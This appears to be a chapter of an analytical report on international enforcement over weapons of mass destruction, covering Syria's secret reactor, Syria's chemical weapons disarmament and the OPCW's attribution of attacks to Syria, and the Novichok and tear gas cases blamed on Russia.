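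The doubt about the evidence was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. The objection about the threat to peace was stronger, but it was an argument against sanctions. Syria's failure to declare the reactor was still a breach, and the Statute obliged the Board to report it. Syria had also had nearly four years to cooperate. The United States considered a milder text without an immediate referral but dropped it after learning that it would win over only one more state.

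### Why the Council did nothing

The UN Secretary-General sent the Board's resolution and Amano's report to the Security Council on 16 June 2011 (UN 2011). The Council imposed no sanctions and adopted no resolution on the reactor. Hibbs had predicted this a week after the Board's vote, because Russia and China had voted against the finding and could veto any resolution that followed. He thought Russia was reacting to NATO's war in Libya and protecting its comfortable relationship with Assad. In October, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning Assad's repression of the protests.

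Russia and China never had to veto a resolution on the reactor, because nobody put one to a vote in the Security Council. Israel had already removed the danger, so even governments that believed the evidence had little reason to work to punish Syria. Hibbs wrote that some of those in the boardroom would be relieved that the resolution would fail in New York. The sponsors could at least say that the Board had upheld its own rules.

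Without pressure from the Council, Assad had no need to answer the agency's questions. In 2024, his last year in power, inspectors took samples at three places linked to the reactor. At one they found many particles of processed uranium, some consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025).

### What inspectors found after Assad

*IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reports that Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. The agency did not know about the most important site.

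Israel and the United States had been watching a storage site they called Site 99. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell, and later threatened to strike again if the nuclear material stayed there or Syria tried to reach it. When American officials raised the matter, the new Syrian government said it had not known about the material. In the summer of 2026 Israel detected movement nearby and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA.

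On 17 July Syria wrote to the agency to declare a store of nuclear material, apparently the same one. Grossi went there in August. He also visited a store of graphite and the reactor site, where Syrian crews were digging out the remains. On 1 September he sent the Board a confidential report, which several news agencies saw. Its main findings were:

- The building at Deir ez-Zor was a reactor under construction. Excavation had uncovered its cooling system.
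- Syria had made the fuel itself, in a plant it never declared.
- The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in finished fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste.
- Syria had planned to use another site for reprocessing (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026)).

Syria had roughly 50 tonnes of uranium ready, about one full load for a Yongbyon-type reactor. North Korea's 1994 load contained enough plutonium for four or five weapons.

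Grossi told reporters that the reactor "was almost completed". He also thought it "very possible" that Assad's government had set off its own explosions at the site to hinder an investigation (Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). He would not say that Syria had wanted a bomb, because the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). That is proper caution for an inspector, but other explanations are hard to find, since a reactor that efficiently makes plutonium, a secret fuel plant and a planned reprocessing site are the main parts of a plutonium bomb programme. The inspectors found no sign that Syria had extracted any plutonium.

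### Closing the file

Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution that ended the case, and the Board adopted it without objection. Delegates applauded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*. The Board terminated its 2011 resolution and commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance". The Board had treated Romania's new government in much the same way in 1992.

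The 2011 finding was therefore of some use, even though the Council ignored it, because it gave a government that wanted to restore Syria's standing a specific charge to clear and a known way to do so. In *Syria*, Britain's representative, Farrey (2026), told the Board that it had been right to keep the case on its agenda until then.

She also said that there was "a wider story to be told", including where the uranium had come from. The excavation was unfinished. Grossi said that he had no instructions to investigate North Korea's part in the project, and the Council's panel of experts on North Korea, which might have traced the suppliers, had closed in 2024. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, criticises the Board for closing the legal case without answering that question. The Board would answer that Syria had now declared what it was accused of hiding, and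 that keeping its new government in breach would be a poor way to learn about North Korea. But no other body has taken on the question.

The uranium also remains in Syria, under IAEA seals and surveillance, although American officials had expected the agency to oversee its removal by the end of 2026. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* points out that Syria has no technical use for it, because the country's only research reactor runs on a different fuel. Syria has still not accepted the Additional Protocol.

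### What the strike achieved and what it cost

The 2026 discoveries support Israel's main claim about the raid. The reactor was real and nearly finished, and its first load of fuel existed. Nobody has found evidence that Syria built another. Iraq's secret programme grew after Israel bombed Osirak, but Syria depended on a North Korean design and was at war with its own people from 2011. In August 2008 Israeli commandos also killed Mohammed Suleiman, the general whom Israel held responsible for the project. The raid's supporters add that Islamic State controlled much of Deir ez-Zor province from 2014 to 2017 and might otherwise have captured a working reactor there.

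Diplomacy might also have stopped the reactor. If Bush had published the photographs in the summer of 2007, Syria would have had to explain an intact building, which is much harder to deny than levelled ground. But Syria could have stalled while it loaded the fuel, as North Korea had stalled over its waste sites, and a strike on a running reactor would have been far more dangerous. On the evidence Israel had, with perhaps two months left, the raid was more reliable than an inspection that Syria could refuse.

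The 2007 bombing was a poor way to find out what else Syria had. Yadlin said Israel concentrated on the main building because any uranium left over would lose its value without the reactor. That was largely true while Assad was in power, because Syria could neither enrich the uranium nor make plutonium from it. But an enrichment plant that left 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste could get about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium-235 out of Syria's 73 tonnes, twelve times what the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. Iran, Syria's ally, had such plants, though it also had far more natural uranium of its own. Israel's later bombing of the entrances to Site 99 suggests it no longer considered the remaining uranium harmless.

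For almost nineteen years the IAEA did not know that this uranium existed. Iran blames the raid for such gaps in the agency's knowledge. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), its delegation says that one of the agency's deputy heads acknowledged in September that attacks had impeded access to sites in Syria. The bombing did destroy evidence, and the threat of more bombing gave Syria an excuse. But Israel did not bomb the fuel plant or the store in 2007. Inspectors missed those because Assad's government hid them and refused further visits, and because the Council did not press it to relent.

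Israel and the United States made the loss of evidence worse by not telling the IAEA in September 2007 what they knew about the building, while the wreckage was still on the ground. Syria might well have turned inspectors away, but the Board could then have acted on that refusal in 2007. Instead, it had to argue in 2011 over an inference about what the building had been.

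## Syria's chemical weapons: disarmament under threat, vetoes and strikes

The UN Security Council ignored Syria's reactor, but in 2013 it acted on Syria's chemical weapons little more than five weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. Faced with an American threat to bomb, President Assad agreed to give up his arsenal. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept part of the programme hidden and went on using gas. Investigators repeatedly named the Syrian air force as the attacker, but Russia vetoed every attempt to punish Syria through the Council. The United States bombed Syria twice, and other governments turned to votes at the OPCW and to their own courts.

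### Ghouta and the threat of force

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. American intelligence estimated 1,429 deaths, and other governments gave much lower figures. UN inspectors led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström were already in the capital to investigate earlier reports of gas attacks. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had sent them under the same authority that Pérez de Cuéllar used in 1984. They reached the suburbs five days after the attack and sampled soil, rocket parts and survivors' blood. On 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets, and Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

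President Obama had said a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line" for him. He prepared missile strikes, but on 29 August the British House of Commons voted against taking part, by 285 to 272. Two days later Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September a reporter asked his secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could still avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could if he handed over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he was not about to do it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. On 14 September Kerry and Lavrov agreed on terms in Geneva, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

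### What the Council promised in resolution 2118

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118 on 27 September, hours after the OPCW's Executive Council had set a timetable for destroying the weapons. The Security Council determined that the use of chemical weapons in Syria was a threat to international peace, a finding required before it can impose sanctions, and ordered Syria to cooperate with the OPCW. The order was binding even though the Security Council did not invoke Chapter VII, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions.

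In paragraph 21, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria did not comply or if anyone used chemical weapons there. The paragraph did not name the measures or say who would judge that a breach had occurred. The Council would have to agree on both in a second resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Russia had insisted on this second step. The United States and France had wanted the first resolution to be under Chapter VII, but accepted a commitment to use Chapter VII after a breach.

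Under resolution 2118, a single veto could protect a violator. The snapback mechanism that the Council adopted for Iran two years later avoided this problem. In March 2015, as reports of chlorine attacks mounted, the Council repeated its promise of Chapter VII measures in resolution 2209, but it never imposed any.

### What Syria gave up and what it kept

The disarmament operation took place during a civil war. Syria missed several early deadlines, but the last declared chemicals left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014 aboard Danish and Norwegian ships. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States processed most of the rest. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

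The threat of air strikes achieved more than the strikes probably would have, although Obama's critics say that he damaged American credibility by drawing a line and not enforcing it. Strikes could not have safely destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the planned attack was never meant to. Even with Congress reluctant to support it, the threat worked for a demand that Syria could meet by a fixed date, in front of inspectors. It did much less to prevent later gas attacks, once the ships had left and American bombers were no longer standing by.

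One reason was chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria did not have to surrender, although using it as a weapon is forbidden. The other reason was that Syria's declaration was false. From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists checked it against samples, documents and interviews. They found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had not declared any, and could not verify its claim to have converted some 2,000 chemical bombs to conventional use before it joined the Convention. In 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli air raid had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that were evidence in an investigation. Syria had moved them without the inspectors' permission.

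The specialists eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they had settled only seven by May 2026, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the inspectors had information about more than 100 others.

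### Confirming an attack and naming the attacker

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chlorine attacks. The mission could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but it could not say who, even when evidence such as a cylinder falling from a helicopter pointed to the attacker. By September it had confirmed with a "high degree of confidence" that attackers had used chlorine repeatedly in villages in the north.

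Many governments wanted an official answer about who was responsible. On 7 August 2015 the Council, including Russia, unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, led by a three-person panel. When the fact-finding mission confirmed an attack, the joint investigation would try to identify those behind it.

The panel first chose nine cases and reached a conclusion in four. In 2016 it blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. Helicopters had dropped the chlorine in each attack, and only the government had helicopters in the area. The panel blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on Marea in August 2015. In the other cases the evidence was too weak or contradictory to reach a conclusion. Russia disputed the findings against Syria but voted in November 2016 to extend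 the investigation for a year.

### The evidence from Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Idlib province, killed at least 83 people, according to a UN commission of inquiry. The fact-finding mission confirmed sarin in June. On 26 October the joint investigation reported that it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible. It relied on several kinds of evidence:

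- Syrian aircraft were close to the town between 6.30 and 7 a.m., when the attack took place.
- The sarin came from a crater in a road. Specialists who studied its shape thought that an aerial bomb had most probably made it, and found it less likely that someone had set off a device on the ground.
- Two metal parts from the crater matched the filling caps of Syrian chemical bombs.
- Samples from the town contained impurities typical of Syria's own sarin.

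Syria made sarin by mixing isopropanol, a common alcohol, with a compound known as DF. The OPCW had samples of the DF that Syria surrendered in 2014. Laboratories found that Syria's production method left marker chemicals in the DF, including hexafluorophosphate, and found the same markers at Khan Shaykhun. The investigators concluded that the attackers had very probably made the sarin with DF from the Syrian stockpile. If so, Syria had not surrendered the whole stockpile, unless someone had stolen part of it. The chemistry could not show who had dropped the bomb, so the investigators also needed evidence from the aircraft and the crater.

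Russia objected to the investigators' methods. They had not visited Khan Shaykhun, had interviewed witnesses in another country, and had relied on samples that people in rebel territory had collected with no inspector present. They had visited Shayrat, the air base the United States said the aircraft had flown from, but had taken no samples there. Russia also argued that the aircraft had come no closer to the town than about five kilometres, too far away to hit it, and that someone had set off the sarin on the ground.

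Some of these criticisms were fair. Sampling the air base would have been an obvious step. The panel reported that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as arriving before the attack, and it did not establish whether this was due to chaotic record-keeping or staging. But armed groups held the town, and somebody had filled the crater with concrete. Samples from the crater that the Syrian government handed over also contained sarin. A weapons specialist told the panel that a bomb released at that distance could have reached the town, depending on the aircraft's height and speed.

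Russia could have used its objections to ask for a better investigation, and it did propose new rules. Its draft would have set aside the Khan Shaykhun finding until investigators had visited the site. Only three other members supported it.

### Six vetoes

Between February 2017 and April 2018, Russia vetoed six draft resolutions about chemical weapons in Syria. China joined the first veto, and Bolivia, an elected member, voted against all six drafts.

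| Date | What the veto blocked | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Sanctions on Syrian officials and companies after the joint investigation's 2016 findings | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 April 2017 | A condemnation of the Khan Shaykhun attack and a demand for Syrian flight records | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 October 2017 | A one-year extension of the joint investigation | 11 | 2 | 2 |
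| 16 November 2017 | A second attempt at a one-year extension | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November 2017 | An extension of 30 days to allow more talks | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 April 2018 | A new body to identify attackers, three days after the attack on Douma | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Only the February 2017 draft would have carried out the promise in resolution 2118. It came four months after the joint investigation finished its first findings, so the Council had the proof its members had asked for. In October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation, saying the Council should read the report before deciding on the investigators' future. Once the report appeared, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the investigation, and it closed.

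After the attack on Douma, Russia proposed its own version of a new investigative body. It wanted the members of the Security Council to decide who was responsible, which would have allowed Russia to veto the finding as well as the penalty. The draft resolution received six votes, too few to pass.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base. The Trump administration did not wait for the fact-finding mission, and the joint investigation did not blame the Syrian government until six months later. President Trump said that preventing the spread and use of chemical weapons was a "vital national security interest" of the United States, but his government offered no argument under international law. Syrian aircraft were flying from the base again within a day or so.

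On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, a besieged town in Ghouta. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research centre in the Barzah district of Damascus and at a storage depot and a bunker near Homs. The OPCW's fact-finding team arrived in Damascus the same day to investigate the Douma attack. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah in November 2017 and reported no activity that broke the Convention. Either the inspectors had missed something or the allies bombed a site that no longer mattered much.

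The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and neither applied. Britain published a legal position arguing that humanitarian intervention was lawful if there was convincing evidence, generally accepted internationally, of extreme suffering that needed urgent relief, if there was no practicable alternative, and if the force was limited to what was necessary. France stressed Syria's breaches of the Convention and of resolution 2118. American officials relied mainly on the president's powers under the US constitution.

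Few governments accept the British doctrine. It also depends on evidence that others generally accept, and the strikes came before the inspectors had seen the site. But the Council did not condemn the strikes. On 14 April, only China and Bolivia joined Russia in voting for its draft resolution to do so. Many governments evidently thought the strikes were illegal, or at least legally doubtful, but did not want to defend Assad by saying so.

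Did chemical attacks become rarer? The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, attributes 217 of them to government forces and dates them by the resolutions and decisions that were meant to stop them:

| Period | Attacks by government forces | Roughly per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to resolution 2118 (September 2013) | 33 | 3.6 |
| Resolution 2118 to resolution 2209 (March 2015) | 69 | 4 |
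| Resolution 2209 to resolution 2235 (August 2015) | 56 | 11 |
| Resolution 2235 to the OPCW vote of June 2018 | 58 | 1.7 |
| After June 2018 | 1 | almost none |

The network's count includes cases that the OPCW has not confirmed, and other counts differ. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin had counted 336 attacks by early 2019 and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. By the network's count, the rate of attacks was already falling after August 2015, when the Council first gave investigators the power to name the attacker. Russia was also preparing then to enter the war on Assad's side, and its bombing reduced his army's need for gas.

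The 2017 strike did not end the attacks. Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on Saraqib the following February and on Douma in April. No UN or OPCW investigation has confirmed a sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun, so the strike may have persuaded Assad to keep to chlorine, which is less deadly. The change after the larger 2018 strikes was more striking, since attacks nearly stopped, but by then Assad was winning the war. The day after the Douma attack, rebels there agreed to leave. His forces retook most of the remaining rebel areas by July, and a Russian–Turkish agreement in September halted the planned assault on Idlib. The 2018 strikes probably had some effect, but it is hard to tell how much from the number of attacks, because there were also far fewer besieged towns left to attack.

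### Moving attribution to The Hague

Russia could veto a new investigation in the Security Council but not at the OPCW. Britain called for a special session of the Conference, which voted by 82 to 24 on 27 June 2018 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of those voting, or 71. Russia argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no such power and that the task belonged to the Security Council. The majority relied on Article VIII, which makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance. That November, Russia tried to block funding for the new work, but the Conference approved the budget by 99 votes to 27.

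The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It examined attacks that the fact-finding mission had confirmed but on which the joint investigation had reached no conclusion. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team has no power to demand documents or testimony, assign criminal guilt or make a formal finding of non-compliance. That finding is left to the OPCW's governing bodies. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court requires.

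| Report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

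Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020) reproduces the first report's conclusions, which identify the aircraft involved. The report concluded, for example, that on 25 March 2017 a helicopter from Hama dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital, and that five days later an Su-22 of the 50th Brigade flew from Shayrat and dropped an M4000 bomb containing sarin, which affected at least 60 people. Syria called the second report "fabricated" and denied ever using poison gas, as it had throughout the war.

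The Douma case was the most disputed. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that one OPCW engineer thought someone had probably placed the two cylinders by hand. A second former inspector said the organisation had suppressed doubts about the chemistry. Russia cited both as proof of a cover-up. The OPCW replied that the two men had left the investigation, or had played a minor part in it, before most of the analysis took place. The identification team tested the staging theory again and rejected it in 2023, concluding that at least one helicopter under the command of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped the cylinders.

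For Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and examined the ruptured cylinder, which the OPCW had kept since April 2017. To check whether the scene had been staged, specialists measured chloride in the corrosion, looked for chemical changes that chlorine causes in paint, and studied how the brass valve had decayed. The team concluded that a helicopter had dropped the cylinder near a hospital in a cave system, injuring 35 people whom it could name. The report appeared more than nine years after the attack. This was the team's first investigation in which Syria cooperated, because Assad had fallen by then.

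### Suspending Syria's vote

With the Ltamenah report, the OPCW's governing bodies finally had a named violator. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the three attacks and any weapons it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, one more than required. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and nine abstained. Syria did none of what the Council asked.

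On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office, the first such penalty on any member. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the penalty as "largely symbolic". That seems right, because Syria could still attend meetings and a government that had ignored threats from the Council was unlikely to mind losing its vote.

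In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended collective measures under Article XII for the first time. It urged all parties to tighten controls on exports to Syria of chemicals and equipment that could help it make weapons. Forty-five parties abstained.

Seven years and eight months passed between the Ghouta attack and the suspension. In that time, two international bodies found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons in eight attacks. Better attribution gave governments grounds for their own sanctions and created a record that nobody could veto, but it did not change the penalty available at the UN Security Council.

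### Criminal cases

Syria had never joined the International Criminal Court, so only the UN Security Council could refer its crimes to the court's prosecutor. Russia and China vetoed a referral in May 2014. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created a body to collect evidence and prepare case files for courts that did have jurisdiction. The OPCW's identification team shares information with that body.

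France went furthest in pursuing Assad through the courts. Survivors of the Ghouta attack and a group of Syrian and international organisations filed a complaint there, and in November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled Assad's warrant because he had been a sitting head of state when the judges issued it. The court noted that he no longer held office, and the judges issued a new warrant within days. Assad has lived in Moscow since he lost power, and Russia has shown no sign of handing him over.

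Suppliers were easier to prosecute. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of shipping isopropanol, an alcohol used to make sarin, to Syria without the required licences.

Syria now holds more suspects than any other country. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that 18 people, including senior officers, are in custody and face proceedings before a specialised court. Trying them in Syria avoids the problem of immunity and keeps the court close to the witnesses. But the judges will be trying officials of a government that Syria's current leaders overthrew, and Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* warns that the proceedings could turn into selective prosecution of opponents.

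### The weapons found after Assad

Rebels drove Assad out in December 2024. The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus two months later, and from March 2025 his teams visited suspected sites with the new government's help. Syria gave them boxes of documents and access to former weapons scientists. Some evidence had already gone, and in 2026 the Syrian army opened an investigation into 75 undeclared cylinders missing from a site near Aleppo. Inspectors had to leave the country on 17 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, and did not resume work there until spring.

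At the start of May a team went to undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. It found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 munitions and the finds included ingredients for sarin. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents and the empty munitions.

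In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Council on 3 September that these were the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014. According to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the American delegate described the munitions awaiting destruction as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta.

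At the same meeting Russia praised the new government and blamed the OPCW for the long delay. It said the inspectors had politicised the gaps in Syria's declaration for more than ten years to keep pressure on Damascus. The discoveries undermine that charge, because the inspectors had said all along that munitions and facilities were missing from the declaration, and they found some when a government let them look.

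The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar that 66 other states had co-sponsored. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all three of the 2020 demands first. Syria had not met them all, so in November 2025 the Conference allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made". The Conference's decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it creates no precedent.

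Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which spent years documenting the attacks, defends this in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* as returning Syria's rights while leaving its duties in place. Restoring the vote early rewards a government for opening its sites, and withholding it until the last issue was closed might have punished the new authorities for secrets that Assad's officials had destroyed or taken with them. But early restoration also leaves the OPCW with one less thing to offer if cooperation falters.

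Israel has bombed Syrian military sites many times since Assad's fall, partly to keep chemical weapons from the new rulers. Syria told the Security Council that the raids had halted some destruction work and led to cancelled inspection visits. Nobody has independently measured the effect, but raids on suspected sites can bury or scatter the evidence that inspectors need, as happened at Syria's reactor.

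The search is unfinished. In early November 2026 an OPCW team identified what it believed was more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month a Syrian delegation in The Hague asked for a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures on Syria, Arab News reported. Katoub had already told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

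## Russia: chemical weapons findings against a permanent member of the Council

Russia vetoed sanctions on Syria over its chemical attacks, and it could veto any proposed against Russia. Since 2018 Britain, Germany and Ukraine have each brought the OPCW evidence of a chemical attack that they blame on Russia. OPCW laboratories identified the chemical in all three cases, but the OPCW has never said who used it. The Security Council has passed no resolution on any of the three. Governments imposed their own penalties, and since 2023 the OPCW's members have refused to elect Russia to its Executive Council.

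### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in the English city of Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed, and Britain asked the OPCW to check their finding.

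An OPCW team took its own samples from the patients and from contaminated places, and collected portions of the British samples for comparison. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found almost no impurities in it, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). Britain told the Executive Council that such purity suggested "a highly sophisticated laboratory" (UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting*). The purity points towards a state but does not show which one.

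On 30 June the same chemical poisoned Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess in the nearby town of Amesbury, and Sturgess died. It came from a small bottle in Rowley's house and was 97 to 98 per cent pure. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) on Amesbury, moisture and unknown storage conditions made it impossible to tell whether the samples from the two towns came from one batch.

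The case against Russia rests on police evidence, which the OPCW did not examine. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two men who had flown from Moscow under false names. Cameras had recorded them near Skripal's house, and police reported traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. The government said they were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin had authorised the attack.

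Russia denied any part in it, and the two men said on television that they had gone to see the cathedral. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW answered that its own staff had put a related chemical into a control sample to test the laboratories. Russia also objected that Britain had given it about a day to explain itself, although the Convention allows ten days to answer a formal request. Russia asked the Executive Council for a joint investigation with Britain, but only six members voted in favour, while 15 voted against and 17 abstained.

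Russia's complaint about the deadline was fair, but it does not answer the evidence from the cameras or the hotel room. Britain could have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia but did not. A few grams of nerve agent are easy to move, and Russia would have presented an inspection that found nothing as proof of its innocence.

### Navalny

Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020. Two days later a plane took him to Berlin, where doctors concluded that he had been exposed to a Novichok nerve agent. Laboratories in France and Sweden reached the same conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association.

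Germany then turned to the OPCW, whose team watched hospital staff take blood and urine and sent the samples to two laboratories. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) reports that the laboratories found signs of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nerves need. It resembled two groups of agents that the Convention's parties had added to its list of controlled chemicals after Salisbury, but was not on the list. Using it was still illegal because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020), the Convention bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, and listing one adds a duty to declare and destroy it.

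The samples could not show where Navalny had absorbed the poison or who had given it to him. In October, France and Germany stated that, given the rarity of the agent and the place where he fell ill, they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian responsibility. In December, the investigative group Bellingcat published phone and travel records which suggested that officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had followed him for years.

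Russia's foreign ministry called the OPCW's result part of "a pre-planned conspiracy scenario" and suggested the laboratories had links to Western militaries (Sputnik). Putin said he had personally asked prosecutors whether Navalny could go abroad for treatment, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry. If true, this is some evidence in Russia's favour, though it does not explain the poison.

In October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to send experts. The director general agreed, on condition that Russia gave the team the usual legal protections and that Navalny consented to the use of his medical records (OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*). The OPCW sent Russia a draft agreement on 16 November and was still waiting for an answer in December (OPCW 2020). The visit never took place, so Russia kept the samples its own doctors had taken in the first two days, which could have been the best evidence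 in the case.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Britain says that Russia "highly likely" poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). That conclusion comes from governments. In October 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council backed a network of laboratories for biological toxins, which would make it easier for the organization to test such claims itself.

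### Tear gas in the trenches

Riot control agents such as CS, a common tear gas, irritate the eyes and lungs for a short time. Police may use them, but the Convention forbids their use as a method of warfare. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* describes how a gas grenade in a dugout forces soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them.

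In May 2024 the OPCW still considered the accusations Russia and Ukraine were making against each other "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked it to test samples from the front. The OPCW reported the results in OPCW (2024), OPCW (2025) and its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025).

| Report | Incidents in Dnipropetrovsk region | Samples | Where laboratories found CS or its by-products |
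|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | One grenade, two of soil | The grenade and the soil beside it; a trace in soil ten metres away |
| February 2025 | Mariivka and Illinka, three dates in October 2024 | Four grenades, five of soil and plants | All four grenades, and the soil and plants where they had lain |
| June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, four of soil and plants, parts of a drone | Both grenades and the ground around them; very low levels on the drone |

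Ukrainian investigators collected all of these samples, and the OPCW's experts took none in the trenches. The experts checked the seals, the dates and locations stored in the video files and the messages on soldiers' phones, and they interviewed witnesses without Ukrainian officials in the room. They concluded that the chain of custody, the record of who had held each sample, was unbroken. That makes later tampering unlikely, but it protects less against someone planting a grenade before the filming began.

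The February 2025 incident is harder to explain that way. A border guard said he had intercepted the drone's video as it approached and recognised power lines across the Dnieper, near the nuclear plant that Russia occupies. The soldiers shot the drone down about 30 metres from their position. Their account is evidence that a drone carried the grenades, but it comes from only one side.

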